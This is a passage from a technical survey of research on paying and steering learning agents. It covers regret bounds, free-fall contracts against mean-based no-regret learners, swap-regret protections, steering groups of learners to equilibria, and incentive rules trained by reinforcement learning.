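Liu and Ratliff then let the agent ignore its averages and choose any action, with a probability that falls at the rate Dogan and colleagues assumed. One such choice can ruin a binary search or make the principal reject a good action, so the principal repeats each step.

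The principal searches for each price several times, so that at least one search is very likely to be free of interruptions. It doesn't know which one, so it sorts the results and tries the lowest payment first. If the agent refuses too often, the principal moves to the next payment. It also tests each promising action several times and rejects the action only if it fails most of the time.

The payments now need a margin of about T^(−1/3), and the principal has to pay for rejected actions about T^(2/3) times. Regret rises to order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Liu and Ratliff leave open whether a better method could bring regret back to √T. If the agent knows its true average rewards and departs from its best choice only when it experiments, as Dogan and colleagues assume, another version of the method achieves √T.

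| How the agent chooses | Method | Rate | Over a million rounds | Price in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly best option, with rare mistakes | Random offers | T^(11/12) | 316,000 | Fixed |
| Truly best option, with rare mistakes | Elimination | √T | 1,000 | Fixed |
| Standard bandit algorithm | BELGIC | T^(3/4) | 32,000 | Fixed |
| Running averages | Elimination | √T | 1,000 | Moving |
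| Running averages, with some experiments | Elimination | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | Moving |

The figures leave out constants, logarithms and the number of actions.

### Regret against a moving price

The last column of the table matters because a regret bound guarantees something different when it is measured against a price that changes between rounds. BELGIC's regret measures how far the principal falls short of what it could earn if the agent knew its own true rewards. When the agent chooses by the average rewards it has seen so far, Liu and Ratliff instead compare the principal in each round with one that knows those averages and makes the best offer for that round.

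Suppose the cooler setting saves the landlord 4 an evening. After one bad night, the tenant's price for accepting it is 6, but it would be 2 if the tenant knew the true averages. A landlord who never pays has no regret against the moving price, because paying 6 to save 4 would lose money each evening. But if the landlord paid for some trial evenings, the tenant could learn the averages, and the landlord could then gain close to 2 an evening. The moving benchmark treats the agent's experience as fixed, so it does not count the loss from leaving the agent with a mistaken opinion.

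Liu and Ratliff's method avoids this trap because it gets the agent to try every action repeatedly. But an average over 100 tries can easily be wrong by 0.05. If the agent's favourite is a rejected action, that error changes the price of every other action, and could cost the principal 500 over 10,000 rounds. The moving benchmark includes this 500 in the price, so the method's √T rate is not directly comparable with BELGIC's T^(3/4).

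Benchmarks matter even more when the principal can't pay. Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, study two learners in a game where one moves first and the other responds. They show that at least one player's regret, measured against the standard benchmarks, can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

For example, suppose the second player earns 0.501 from one action and 0.5 from another, while the first player earns 1 from the first action and nothing from the second. The second player can't reliably detect a difference of 0.001 in 10,000 rounds, so it may choose the second action half the time. It loses almost nothing, but the first player loses about 5,000. Donahue and colleagues propose a weaker benchmark that allows for small mistakes, and give algorithms under which both players' regret against it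 grows as T^(2/3). More simply, a principal that can pay could add 0.05 for the first action, which would make the difference large enough for the second player to notice.

### Paying a learner in an MDP

Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, extends BELGIC's approach to an MDP. The two parties play T episodes with a fixed number of rounds each. The principal first estimates the price of every action in every state by batched binary search, then runs a learning algorithm for MDPs on its own rewards minus the estimated prices. By Helou's theorem, the average loss of joint surplus goes to zero as T grows.

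The theorem assumes that the agent's regret over T episodes is at most C · T^κ with high probability, where κ is less than 1. Helou's definition of regret compares the agent with the policy that would be best for it without payments. Read literally, this makes the assumption too weak, because an agent that followed its default policy and ignored every payment would have no regret, and no payment could redirect it. The proof needs the agent to do nearly as well as the best response to the payments on offer.

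The other main assumption is that the agent visits every state on the order of T^α times in each batch, where α is greater than κ. The principal can't learn a price in a state that the agent never reaches, and it can't pay the agent to go there without knowing the prices along the way. If reaching a state requires choosing correctly between two actions ten times in a row, an agent that chooses at random gets there on average once in 1,024 attempts. The theorem doesn't show how the principal could get the agent to explore enough to meet this assumption.

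The stated limit on the joint loss, apart from logarithmic factors, is the sum of T^α for the search, T^γ for the principal's learning and T^κ for the agent's mistakes, where γ is the exponent of the principal's learning algorithm. The T^κ term looks too small. If the principal pays T^(−β) more than the price, the agent loses only that much with each departure, so it could depart about T^(κ+β) times without its regret exceeding T^κ. The theorem's conditions keep κ + β below 1, so the average loss would still go to zero, but possibly more slowly than stated. The result also covers only joint surplus, so it doesn't limit how much the principal overpays.

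In Helou's simulation, an agent travels along a line towards a goal. It can move fast and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that lowers the agent's own payoff but reduces the accumulated pollution. The agent uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, and it chooses actions at random in some rounds. Without payments, it mostly moved fast, and pollution built up. When the principal offered a fixed subsidy for the detour, the agent took it more often, especially early in an episode. Average joint surplus rose, and less pollution remained at the end.

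Helou used the same subsidy in every state, set in advance to match the agent's cost of taking the detour. The simulation therefore shows that a payment of roughly the right size can redirect a learning agent, but it does not test the two-phase method for finding that payment.

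## Since 2024: contracts against an agent that follows a no-regret rule

In the models so far, an agent that is still learning costs the principal money through its mistakes. But a principal that knows how the agent learns may be able to profit from that learning. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed how a seller could do this. In each round of its example, a buyer values an item at 1/4 with probability 1/2, at 1/2 with probability 1/4, and at 1 with probability 1/4. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 1/4 a round.

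The seller instead gives the item away in the first half of the rounds and charges 1 in the second half. For each of the three values, the buyer keeps a running total of the gains and losses from taking the item, and takes it while that total is positive. When the value is 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 each time in the first half and loses 1/2 each time in the second. The total reaches zero only in the last round, so the buyer overpays until the end. When the value is 1/4, the total reaches zero a third of the way through the second half, and the buyer then stops buying at that value. The seller earns an average of 1/3 a round, and a more elaborate schedule would bring that close to 1/2, the item's full average value to the buyer.

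This buyer is a mean-based learner, an agent that rarely plays any action whose total past payoff is clearly below the best action's. Formally, over T rounds, the agent plays an action with probability at most η whenever that action's total is more than ηT below another's, where η goes to zero as T grows. One example is the exponential weights rule, which Hartline (2026) reviews in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. If each point of total payoff raises an action's weight by 1 per cent, an action that is 100 points behind its only rival is still chosen with probability 27 per cent, and one that is 1,000 points behind is chosen with probability of about one in 21,000.

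Exponential weights is also a no-regret rule. Even if the principal keeps changing its offers, the agent's average regret against its best fixed action goes to zero as rounds accumulate. But that guarantee leaves room for exploitation, as Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. This is a slightly simplified version of their example, with the principal's payoff first in each pair:

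| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Middle | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Principal plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The principal wants to play Bottom while the agent plays Right. But if the principal plays Bottom more than half the time, the agent's best response is Middle, so no fixed strategy earns the principal more than 0.

Suppose the principal plays Top in the first half of the rounds and Bottom in the second. A mean-based agent plays Left in the first half. Left's total payoff then quickly drops below zero, while Middle's, which is very low after the first half, climbs back to zero only in the last round. The agent therefore plays Right for almost all of the second half, and the principal earns an average of about 1 a round.

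The agent has almost no regret, since no single action would have done noticeably better over all the rounds. But it would have gained 1 in almost every round of the second half by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Swap regret counts such losses:

swap regret = max over π of Σ [payoff from π(action chosen) − payoff from action chosen]

Here π is any rule that replaces each action with another or keeps it, and the sum runs over all rounds. In the example, swap regret is about T/2. An agent is no-swap-regret if its average swap regret goes to zero, so it could not have gained noticeably by replacing every use of one action with another.

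With only two actions, a no-regret agent also has no swap regret, and Deng and colleagues prove that the principal then can't beat the static benchmark. In the project from the one-round analysis, where the agent either works or does not, the principal could offer a bonus of 10 in the first half and nothing in the second. In the first half, working earns the agent 1 more per round than not working, and in the second half the agent keeps working without a bonus until that accumulated advantage is gone. But the average bonus is 5, so the principal earns no more than it would by offering 5 throughout.

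### Paying first and then stopping

Guruganesh and colleagues applied these ideas to contracts in 2024. In their main example, a success is worth 1 to the principal, who sees only whether the agent succeeded. The agent has three actions:

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 |
| Half effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full effort | 1/2 | 1 |

The agent makes half effort for a bonus of at least 1/3 and full effort for a bonus of at least 2/3. With a bonus of 1/3, the principal keeps 2/3 in half of the rounds, and with a bonus of 2/3, it keeps 1/3 in every round. Either way it earns an average of 1/3 a round, the static benchmark, which comes to 400 over 1,200 rounds.

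Suppose the principal pays just over 2/3 per success for 600 rounds and nothing afterwards. The table shows the total the agent would have earned by taking each action from the start. For simplicity, assume the agent always takes the action with the highest total, as mean-based rules nearly do in long relationships.

| After round | No effort | Half effort | Full effort | Principal's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
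| 600 | 0 | 100 | just over 100 | 200 |
| 750 | 0 | 75 | 25 | 275 |
| 900 | 0 | 50 | −50 | 350 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 | 500 |

When the payments stop, the agent loses 1/2 a round from full effort and 1/6 from half effort. It soon switches to half effort and keeps working, because its total stays above zero until the last round. The principal earns 1/3 a round in the first half and 1/2 a round in the second, an average of 5/12. The agent gains 100 in the first half and loses it all in the second. It has no regret, because no single action would have earned it more than zero. But its swap regret is 100, because it would have kept the 100 by making no effort whenever it made half effort.

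Here, the agent works for nothing because the principal paid earlier, whereas a rational agent in the long contracts that economists studied from the 1980s worked for little or nothing because the principal had promised to pay later. A mean-based agent in effect responds to the average of all the bonuses offered so far. That average falls from 2/3 after round 600 to 1/3 after round 1,200, and half effort is the best response to any bonus between those values.

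### Why this form is best

Guruganesh and colleagues call such a scheme a free-fall contract, because the agent drops through its actions once the payments stop. They prove that when the principal uses only linear contracts, some free-fall contract is at least as good as any other sequence. Their proof improves an arbitrary sequence step by step:

1. Find each stretch of rounds in which the agent takes the same action, and replace the bonuses in it with their average. The principal pays the same amount, and the agent ends the stretch with the same totals.
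2. Look for any point where the agent moves up to a more productive action. After the first step, this can happen only if the agent was already indifferent between the two actions, so a tiny extra payment would have induced the better one earlier. The agent's actions therefore never need to move up.
3. Look for any payments made after the agent has started to move down, and shift them to earlier rounds, when the same bonus induces a more productive action.

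Suppose the principal pays a bonus of 2/3 for only 500 rounds and spreads the rest of the bonus money evenly over the last 700. The average bonus still ends at 1/3, but the principal earns 483 instead of 500 because the late bonuses reward half effort instead of full effort.

The best free-fall contract starts at one of the bonuses where the agent changes its action and lets the average fall to another, or else never stops paying. The principal can therefore find it by testing every pair of these bonuses. The share of rounds with payment is the final average divided by the starting bonus. In the example, this share is 1/2. If the principal stopped paying after 480 rounds, the agent would stop working after 960, and the principal would earn only the benchmark of 400.

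With more than two possible outcomes, the theorem still holds if the principal only scales a fixed set of payments up or down, but it fails if the principal can also change the payments relative to one another. Guruganesh and colleagues used a computer search to find a case with four actions and four outcomes in which the best free-fall contract earns at most 0.753 a round and another sequence earns at least 0.764. They do not know whether any algorithm can always find the best sequence.

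In general games, finding a good sequence is hard even for a principal that knows the agent's exact rule. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that, for a broad class of mean-based rules, no efficient method can always find a sequence within a certain fixed loss per round of the best one, unless P = NP. In the games they construct, the principal must prepare options early to benefit from them later, and some options spoil others. Choosing which to prepare is as hard as finding a large group of people in a network with no two connected. Success-or-failure contracts are easier because the agent's state reduces to a single number, the average bonus.

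### When both parties gain

The agent does not always lose from a free-fall contract. Suppose a salesperson can choose zero, low, medium or high effort. Low, medium and high effort cost the salesperson 1, 4 and 16 and bring in average sales of 10, 16 and 32. The principal pays the salesperson a share of sales.

| Share of sales paid | Effort | Principal's average | Salesperson's average |
|---|---|---|---|
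| 1/10 | Low | 9 | 0 |
| 1/2 | Medium | 8 | 4 |
| 3/4 | High | 8 | 8 |
| 3/4 for two-thirds of the rounds, then nothing | High, then medium | 10.7 | 4 |

The best static contract pays 1/10, and the salesperson earns nothing beyond the cost of the effort. The best free-fall contract raises both parties' payoffs. High effort produces a joint surplus of 16, compared with 9 for low effort, but a principal who pays for it in every round keeps too little of the extra sales. Under the free-fall contract, the principal keeps all the sales revenue in the unpaid rounds, which makes high effort worthwhile. The principal does not let the average share fall below 1/2, because the salesperson would then switch to low effort. Low effort would bring in only 10 a round even if the principal paid nothing, which is less than the principal's average under the free-fall contract.

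Guruganesh and colleagues prove that both parties' gains can grow without limit as the number of actions increases, and that such cases remain when the numbers change slightly. A no-swap-regret salesperson would do worse here, because the principal would offer the static share of 1/10. In the three-action example, by contrast, the agent ends up with nothing, and in Braverman and colleagues' auctions the seller can take almost everything.

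### An unknown end date

The principal has to know when the relationship will end to time the last payment correctly. If it plans for 1,200 rounds in the three-action example and the relationship ends after 600, it has earned only the benchmark. If the relationship continues beyond 1,200 rounds, the agent stops working unless the principal starts paying 1/3 again. If it does, the principal earns the benchmark rate from then on, so its extra profit stays at 100. That is 25 per cent of the benchmark after 1,200 rounds, 10 per cent after 3,000 and 2.5 per cent after 12,000.

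A principal that expects this can spread out the advantage. If the end could come at any time between rounds 600 and 1,200, the best schedule fixed in advance pays 2/3 for 400 rounds, nothing for 200, and 2/9 from then on. It is about 17 per cent ahead of the benchmark at every possible end date. In this example, if the latest end date is k times the earliest, the largest advantage that a fixed schedule can guarantee is

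1 / (2(k + 1))

This is 25 per cent when the date is certain but only 4.5 per cent when k is 10.

A principal that chooses among schedules at random can do better on average, but Guruganesh and colleagues prove that there is a limit for it too. They treat a high average bonus as a stock of savings. The principal gets ahead of the benchmark by letting the average fall, and rebuilding it costs money. To stay ahead by a fixed percentage as the rounds accumulate, the principal has to keep drawing on this stock, which eventually runs out. It can't guarantee an advantage of ε, as a share of the benchmark R, once the ratio of the latest to the earliest end date exceeds

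exp(S / (εR))

where S measures the stock at its largest. In the three-action example, S is 1/6 and R is 1/3, so no scheme can guarantee an advantage of 10 per cent if the ratio is above about 148. The result doesn't rule out smaller gains. If a free-fall contract beats the benchmark when the end date is known, some advantage is possible for any finite ratio, though it may be tiny. Free-fall contracts are therefore better suited to a fixed season or campaign than to an open-ended job.

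### What the principal can earn against any rule

In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) ask how far the principal's earnings can depart from the static benchmark when the principal knows only how much regret the agent has. They first show that the principal can get close to the benchmark against any no-regret agent by repeating one fixed strategy.

The principal can add a safety margin to its payments, as in the BELGIC algorithm. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's average regret is at most δ. If the margin makes the target action better for the agent than every alternative by x, the agent can choose another action in at most a fraction δ/x of rounds. Per round, the principal loses on the order of x in higher payments and at most δ/x from the agent's mistakes. These losses are equal when x is √δ, so for a δ of 0.0001 the total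 is on the order of 0.01 per round.

The second result is that against a no-swap-regret agent, the principal can't earn more than the benchmark plus an amount of order δ, where δ is now the agent's average swap regret, even if the principal knows the agent's exact rule and changes its strategy over time. Deng and colleagues had already proved that the excess vanishes. They did this by grouping the rounds according to the agent's action. If the agent's swap regret is low, then in the rounds where it made half effort, half effort must be close to the best response to the average contract in those rounds. The principal can therefore earn little more than the benchmark from them. The same is true for every other action.

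The free-fall contract would fail against such an agent, which would stop working soon after the payments stopped. The principal would finish with little more than 200, instead of the 400 it could have earned by paying a fixed bonus.

The principal's possible loss, of order √δ, is much larger than its possible gain, of order δ. An agent with a δ of 0.0001 could make a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, losing only 0.01 each time while the principal loses as much as 1. Lin and Chen prove that mistakes in the principal's favour cannot help the principal by a similar amount.

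The first result assumes that the principal knows the agent's payoffs. According to *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025), a principal without that knowledge can't always reach the benchmark if it knows only that the agent's rule has no regret. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite games in which finding the principal's best fixed strategy takes exponentially many rounds against some mean-based agents, but only polynomially many against no-swap-regret agents. A mean-based agent responds slowly to a new offer because it averages that offer with all the earlier ones. For example, after 10,000 rounds at a bonus of 1/3, 100 rounds at 2/3 raise the average only to 0.337. Guruganesh and colleagues suggest that a principal can easily learn the agent's costs and success rates by sampling, but that may be too optimistic when the agent has a long memory.

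### Would a real agent notice?

Braverman and colleagues argue that working at a loss for 600 rounds looks foolish only to someone who knows the principal's plan, because the agent can't tell whether the bad rounds are a new norm or an anomaly. They also point out that most standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, so a company that bids with off-the-shelf software could be exploited in this way.

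The argument is weaker for people. A worker whose bonus disappears will probably ask about it long before the average of past bonuses falls to 1/3. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of advertisers on the search engine Bing, which found that most bid in a way consistent with no-regret learning. But no-swap-regret bidders would also fit this finding, so the study doesn't show the advertisers could be exploited.

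An agent can limit its losses without understanding the scheme. If it judged each action only by the last 120 rounds, it would stop working after 60 unpaid rounds. The principal could still gain by stopping payment 60 rounds before the end, but only 10 instead of 100. A principal that knew about the short memory might find other ways to exploit it.

Never bidding more than an item is worth also protects a buyer only partly. In another version of the auction, Braverman and colleagues have the seller accept only bids of 1/2 for the first third of the rounds and then accept bids of 1/4 as well. A winning buyer pays its bid. When the item is worth 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 until the end, even though 1/4 would now win, because bidding 1/2 has earned the buyer more in total. The seller earns 7/24 a round, more than the 1/4 from a fixed price.

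### The agent's choice of rule

An agent can protect itself by using a no-swap-regret rule. Hartline describes Blum and Mansour's method for converting any no-regret rule into one, though the converted rule learns more slowly. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) gives limits on the order of √(T log N) for ordinary regret and √(TN log N) for swap regret, where N is the number of actions and T the number of rounds. With three actions and a million rounds, these are about 1,000 and 1,800, ignoring constants. In the three-action example, a free-fall contract of that length would leave a mean-based agent with swap regret of about 83,000.

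Only a rule with no swap regret protects the agent in every game. Mansour and colleagues prove that if a rule can have swap regret of R, there is a game in which a principal can earn R/2 more in total than the static benchmark. That game may not resemble the agent's own situation, so a mean-based rule could still be safe under a particular contract.

*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) describes another advantage of no-swap-regret rules: no other rule does better in the long run against every possible principal. Another rule can still do better against some principals, as in the salesperson example. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) considers an agent that designs its rule to earn as much as possible on average, given its beliefs about which principals it might face.

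Another reason to choose a no-swap-regret rule is that it makes the principal easier to predict. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of sellers on an online marketplace whose owner knows far more than they do. If the owner can't gain by changing its strategy over time, the sellers don't have to guess what it will do next. But when there are several sellers, it is not enough for each to use a no-swap-regret rule independently.

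These guarantees also fail when the agent has a fixed piece of private information, such as its price. Okumura (2026) proves in *Robust Learning with Private Information* that a principal can then exploit every no-regret rule, including those with no swap regret. Okumura's example is a seller who doesn't know the buyer's valuation, but the method also works for payments.

In the earlier example, the agent's default action costs the principal 10 a round, and the agent's price is 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 6. If the principal must offer the same payment every round, it should offer 6. If it can change the payment, it could start by offering 4 until the agent's behaviour settles. An agent with a price of 2 will learn to accept, because it gains 2 each time it does, while an agent with a price of 6 will learn to refuse. For the remaining rounds, the principal pays just over 2 if the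 agent learned to accept and just over 6 if it learned to refuse, which lowers the principal's expected long-run average cost from 6 to about 5. A farsighted agent with a price of 2 would refuse the offer of 4 to avoid being paid less later, but a no-regret agent can't keep refusing a profitable offer.

Okumura's solution is a rule that checks whether the principal is adapting to the agent. It has three parts:

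1. Explore for a short time in a way that doesn't depend on the agent's private information, and record the results as a baseline.
2. Run an efficient learning rule and keep comparing the results with the baseline.
3. If the results change in a way that suggests the principal is adapting, stop trading with it permanently.

A principal that knows about the threat does better by acting as if it had committed to a fixed policy. Okumura proves that the agent then earns, in the long run, at least what it would get from the best static offer the principal could make without knowing the agent's type. In the example with two prices, the cheaper agent would keep its gain of 4 a round. If the principal's policy really is fixed, the agent also learns roughly as fast as any rule could.

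The protection depends on the principal knowing the rule and believing that the agent will carry out the threat. It could also be expensive if the principal changed its offers for an innocent reason. For example, a landlord might offer a tenant less in summer, when a cooler flat saves less fuel, and the tenant might mistake the change for manipulation and refuse every later offer.

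## Steering groups of learners with temporary payments, 2003 to 2026

A principal that deals with several agents at once can sometimes change their behaviour with a promise that costs it nothing. Suppose two upstream firms each choose between an old production process and a cleaner one. The clean process pays off only if both firms adopt it, because they can then share a treatment plant. These are their profits per round, with Firm A's first:

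| | Firm B clean | Firm B old |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A clean | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Firm A old | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both firms use the old process, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Both firms using the clean process is another Nash equilibrium, and each earns more in it, but a firm that switches first loses 3. A downstream firm would save 1.5 a round if both switched. It could pay each of them just over 3 a round to switch, but it would then lose more than 4.5 a round.

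The downstream firm can instead promise 4 to any firm that uses the clean process while the other uses the old one. Each firm then earns 4 by using the clean process, whatever the other does, and only 3 by using the old one. Both firms switch, and the downstream firm owes them nothing.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2003), in *K-Implementation*, worked out what such promises cost in general. They assume that the principal can see every action and that the agents believe its promises. The agents also avoid any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The least that the principal must actually pay to get a target action from every agent is

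sum over agents of { [the agent's best payoff when the others take their target actions] − [its payoff from its own target action] }

Each term is the payment one agent needs to take its target action when the others take theirs. The total is zero exactly when the target is a Nash equilibrium. An agent may need a much larger payment if the others behave differently, but the principal only has to promise that larger payment.

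The promises can be too generous. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent earns 6 from the fast provider or 4 from the slow one, and half as much if both agents choose the same provider. To separate the agents, the principal promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The first agent then chooses the fast provider, the second chooses the slow one, and the principal pays nothing. But if the agents could share the money, they would both choose the fast provider and collect 16 between them instead of 10. Promising just over 1 to the first agent and just over 4 to the second would also separate them, and they would gain nothing by colluding.

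### Agents that learn by trial and error

Monderer and Tennenholtz's agents recognise at once which actions to avoid, but agents that are still learning make mistakes first, and some of those mistakes trigger payments. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study how much a principal has to spend to move a group of no-regret agents to an equilibrium of its choice in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*.

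While the promise of 4 stands, the clean process earns a firm exactly 1 more than the old one in every round. A firm's regret is therefore at least the number of rounds in which it uses the old process. If each firm's regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, it uses the old process at most 1,000 times. The downstream firm pays only when one firm uses the clean process and the other uses the old one, so it pays in at most 2,000 rounds. That costs at most 8,000 in total, or 0.008 a round, for a saving of almost 1.5 a round. Since a no-regret agent's average regret goes to zero, the average payment also goes to zero.

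Zhang, Farina and colleagues also cover equilibria in which an agent is indifferent between its target action and another. The principal then has to add a small bonus for the target action in every round. The best bonus is about the square root of the agent's average regret, as is the safety margin in Lin and Chen's single-agent case. Ignoring constants, a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds gives a bonus and an average payment of about 0.03 each. If regret grows as √T, the average payment falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

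Although the average payment can vanish, no fixed total budget is enough for relationships of every length. Suppose the downstream firm has 100 to spend. Whenever it makes its promise, one upstream firm could use the clean process and collect 4 while the other stays with the old process. After 25 such rounds the budget is spent, and both firms can return to the old process. The second firm lost 1 in each of those rounds by not switching, but over a long relationship this regret is negligible, so the firm still counts as a no-regret agent.

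### What the principal can see

Steering is harder when each round consists of several moves, as in a hand of poker, and the principal sees only the moves that the agents actually make. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed cap on individual payments is then enough for every game. In their counterexample, each of n agents can either cooperate or play safe, without knowing which of two situations it is in:

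- Usually, one agent acts alone. It earns 1/2 for playing safe and nothing for cooperating.
- Otherwise, the agents act in turn, starting with one picked at random. If they all cooperate, each earns 1. If any agent plays safe, the round ends and they all earn nothing.

Everyone cooperating is an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing safe. The principal could move the agents out of the safe equilibrium by paying an agent for cooperating when it acts alone, but those payments would never end, because agents act alone just as often once everyone cooperates. The principal could instead pay an agent that starts a group round and cooperates when the next agent then plays safe. These payments end once everyone cooperates. However, with n agents, an agent starts a group round only 1/n as often as it acts alone, even while everyone else plays safe, so the payment has to be more than n/2. With 100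 agents that is over 50, although no agent can otherwise earn more than 1 in a round.

Letting the largest payment grow with the number of rounds solves this problem. An agent that follows the target receives a small bonus if all the others follow it too, and a large payment if some do not. The table gives the rates, without constants, when regret grows as √T.

| Moves in each round | What the principal sees | Largest single payment | Average payment | Average over a million rounds |
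|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per agent | All actions | Constant | T^(−1/4) | 0.03 |
| Several | Agents' full plans | Constant | T^(−1/4) | 0.03 |
| Several | Only the moves made | T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) | 0.18 |

These are worst-case limits. Zhang, Farina and colleagues could steer the agents to the exact target in most of their simulated games with individual payments of at most about 8.

Payments alone also fail when the best equilibrium requires agents to act at random. Suppose two agents each earn 1 by choosing the same action and lose 1 otherwise, and the principal wants them to choose different actions. In the principal's best equilibrium, each agent tosses a coin, so their actions differ half the time. But the agents can always settle on the same action instead, and the principal can't prevent this with payments that vanish on average. The principal can solve the problem by tossing the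 coins itself and privately telling each agent what to do. The target action is then to follow the advice, and the principal can steer the agents towards it as before.

### When the payments can't stop

Suppose an upstream firm that keeps the old process while its rival goes clean can undercut the rival and earn 5 instead of 3. It is then no longer an equilibrium for both firms to use the clean process, because each would gain 1 by switching back. The downstream firm therefore has to pay each firm 1 a round, or 2 in total, for as long as it wants both to keep using the clean process.

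The downstream firm should not pay, because the change saves it only 1.5, even though the upstream firms would each earn 4 instead of 3 and the three firms' joint surplus would rise by 3.5. When there is one agent and its actions are visible, the principal gains from paying exactly when the change raises the joint surplus. This rule can fail with several agents, because the principal has to pay each one to give up what it could gain by not cooperating while the others do.

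The principal may be one of the players. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, consider people who use no-regret software to play a game for them and can instruct it to pay the other players' software. In their example, two players earn 1/3 each if both defect. If only the first defects, it earns 2 and the second earns nothing. The first player can have its software pay the second's just over 1/3 for each round in which the second cooperates. The first then earns almost 5/3 a round and the second just over 1/3, but the second would defect again if the payments stopped.

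Kolumbus and colleagues prove that when both players in a two-player game choose their payment rules in their own interest, both do at least as well as they would without payments. But the payments can hurt outsiders, such as the seller in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders can use the payments to keep bids low, which may leave the seller with almost no revenue.

### When the principal doesn't know the agents' payoffs

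The principal needs to know the agents' preferences to decide which changes are worth a permanent payment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* how the principal can learn the preferences of any no-regret agent. An ordinary binary search can fail because the agent may still be responding to earlier offers.

Their method offers a payment for each of the agent's actions and keeps adjusting the payments. Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 0.7 and 0.3 to it, and the principal starts by offering 1 for each. Whenever the agent takes an action, the principal slightly lowers the payment for that action and raises the other by the same amount. The average payments approach 0.8 and 1.2, which make both actions worth 1.5 to the agent. The difference of 0.4 is the price of the second action, meaning the extra payment needed to make it worth as much to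 the agent as the first.

In this example the principal pays about 1 a round while it learns the price, and the number of rounds it needs to find the price to within ε grows as 1/ε². A precision of 0.01 therefore costs on the order of 10,000. With several agents, the principal studies one at a time and pays the others to hold their actions fixed. It uses private signals to tell each agent its role, and the method requires agents to have low regret over the rounds in which they receive each signal.

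The principal then computes the most profitable combination of actions and payments, and pays slightly more than the estimated prices. Its average profit is within order T^(−1/4) of the best it could earn if the agents responded optimally. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that against some no-regret agents, even a principal that knows all the payoffs can't do noticeably better. It could still earn more from agents with exploitable rules, such as mean-based learners, which keep working unpaid after generous early payments.

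Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, extend this approach to rounds with several moves, where the principal sees only the moves made. They return to targets that are already equilibria, so the average payment can shrink to zero. The principal simultaneously learns the agents' preferences, looks for the best equilibrium and steers the agents towards it. Its average shortfall from that equilibrium falls as T^(−1/4) and its average payments as T^(−1/8), up to logarithmic factors.

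Their principal uses a form of binary search. It labels each test with a new signal, and they assume that an agent starts learning afresh under each one. This removes the influence of earlier payments, but software that pools all its experience would not start afresh. The guarantee is also slow to take effect. The proof allows more than 500,000 rounds to find a single price to within 0.1 in a game with several moves.

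### Payment rules trained by reinforcement learning

Other researchers train the payment rule by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through trial and error. Their methods can handle more complicated games but lack general guarantees.

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor trained a principal to give rewards and penalties by predicting how each would change the players' next learning step. Players that would otherwise have learned to defect learned to cooperate. In some games they kept cooperating after the experimenters switched off the principal. In others they still needed incentives, but smaller ones over time. The training penalised large incentives, so the principal took some account of their cost.

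Yang and colleagues, in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), gave each agent its own trainable rule for rewarding the others. In a game where some agents must clean a river so that others can harvest apples, the agents learned to divide the work almost optimally. Training penalized agents for the rewards they gave.

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, count the cost in full by subtracting every payment from the principal's reward. Their agent acts in an MDP, and the principal sees only the results of its actions. When both sides know the MDP, the method alternates between two steps:

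1. Hold the principal's contracts fixed and find the agent's best policy.
2. Hold the agent's way of responding to contracts fixed and find the contracts that are best for the principal.

With T rounds, this takes at most T + 1 repetitions. The first repetition finds the correct contracts for the last round, because no later rounds affect the agent's choice. The second then settles the round before it, and so on. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side makes its best available choice in every state. The principal therefore can't use threats that it would later prefer not to carry out, such as withholding a profitable bonus from an agent that skipped an earlier task.

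When the MDP is unknown, Ivanov and colleagues replace the exact calculations with neural networks that learn from experience. They first train the principal with access to the agent's estimates of each action's value, which a real principal would rarely have. They then test the contracts on a separate agent whose workings the principal can't see. Because the estimates are imperfect, the principal can also pay a little extra to keep the agent from deviating from the plan.

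Their largest experiment used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a seven-by-seven grid for 50 steps. A coin is worth 5 to the agent of the same colour and 1 to the other, so an agent that takes a coin of the other colour gains 1 but may deprive the other agent of 5. The principal learned when to pay the agents so that they left each other's coins alone. A simpler, hand-written payment rule with the same total subsidy produced significantly less welfare.

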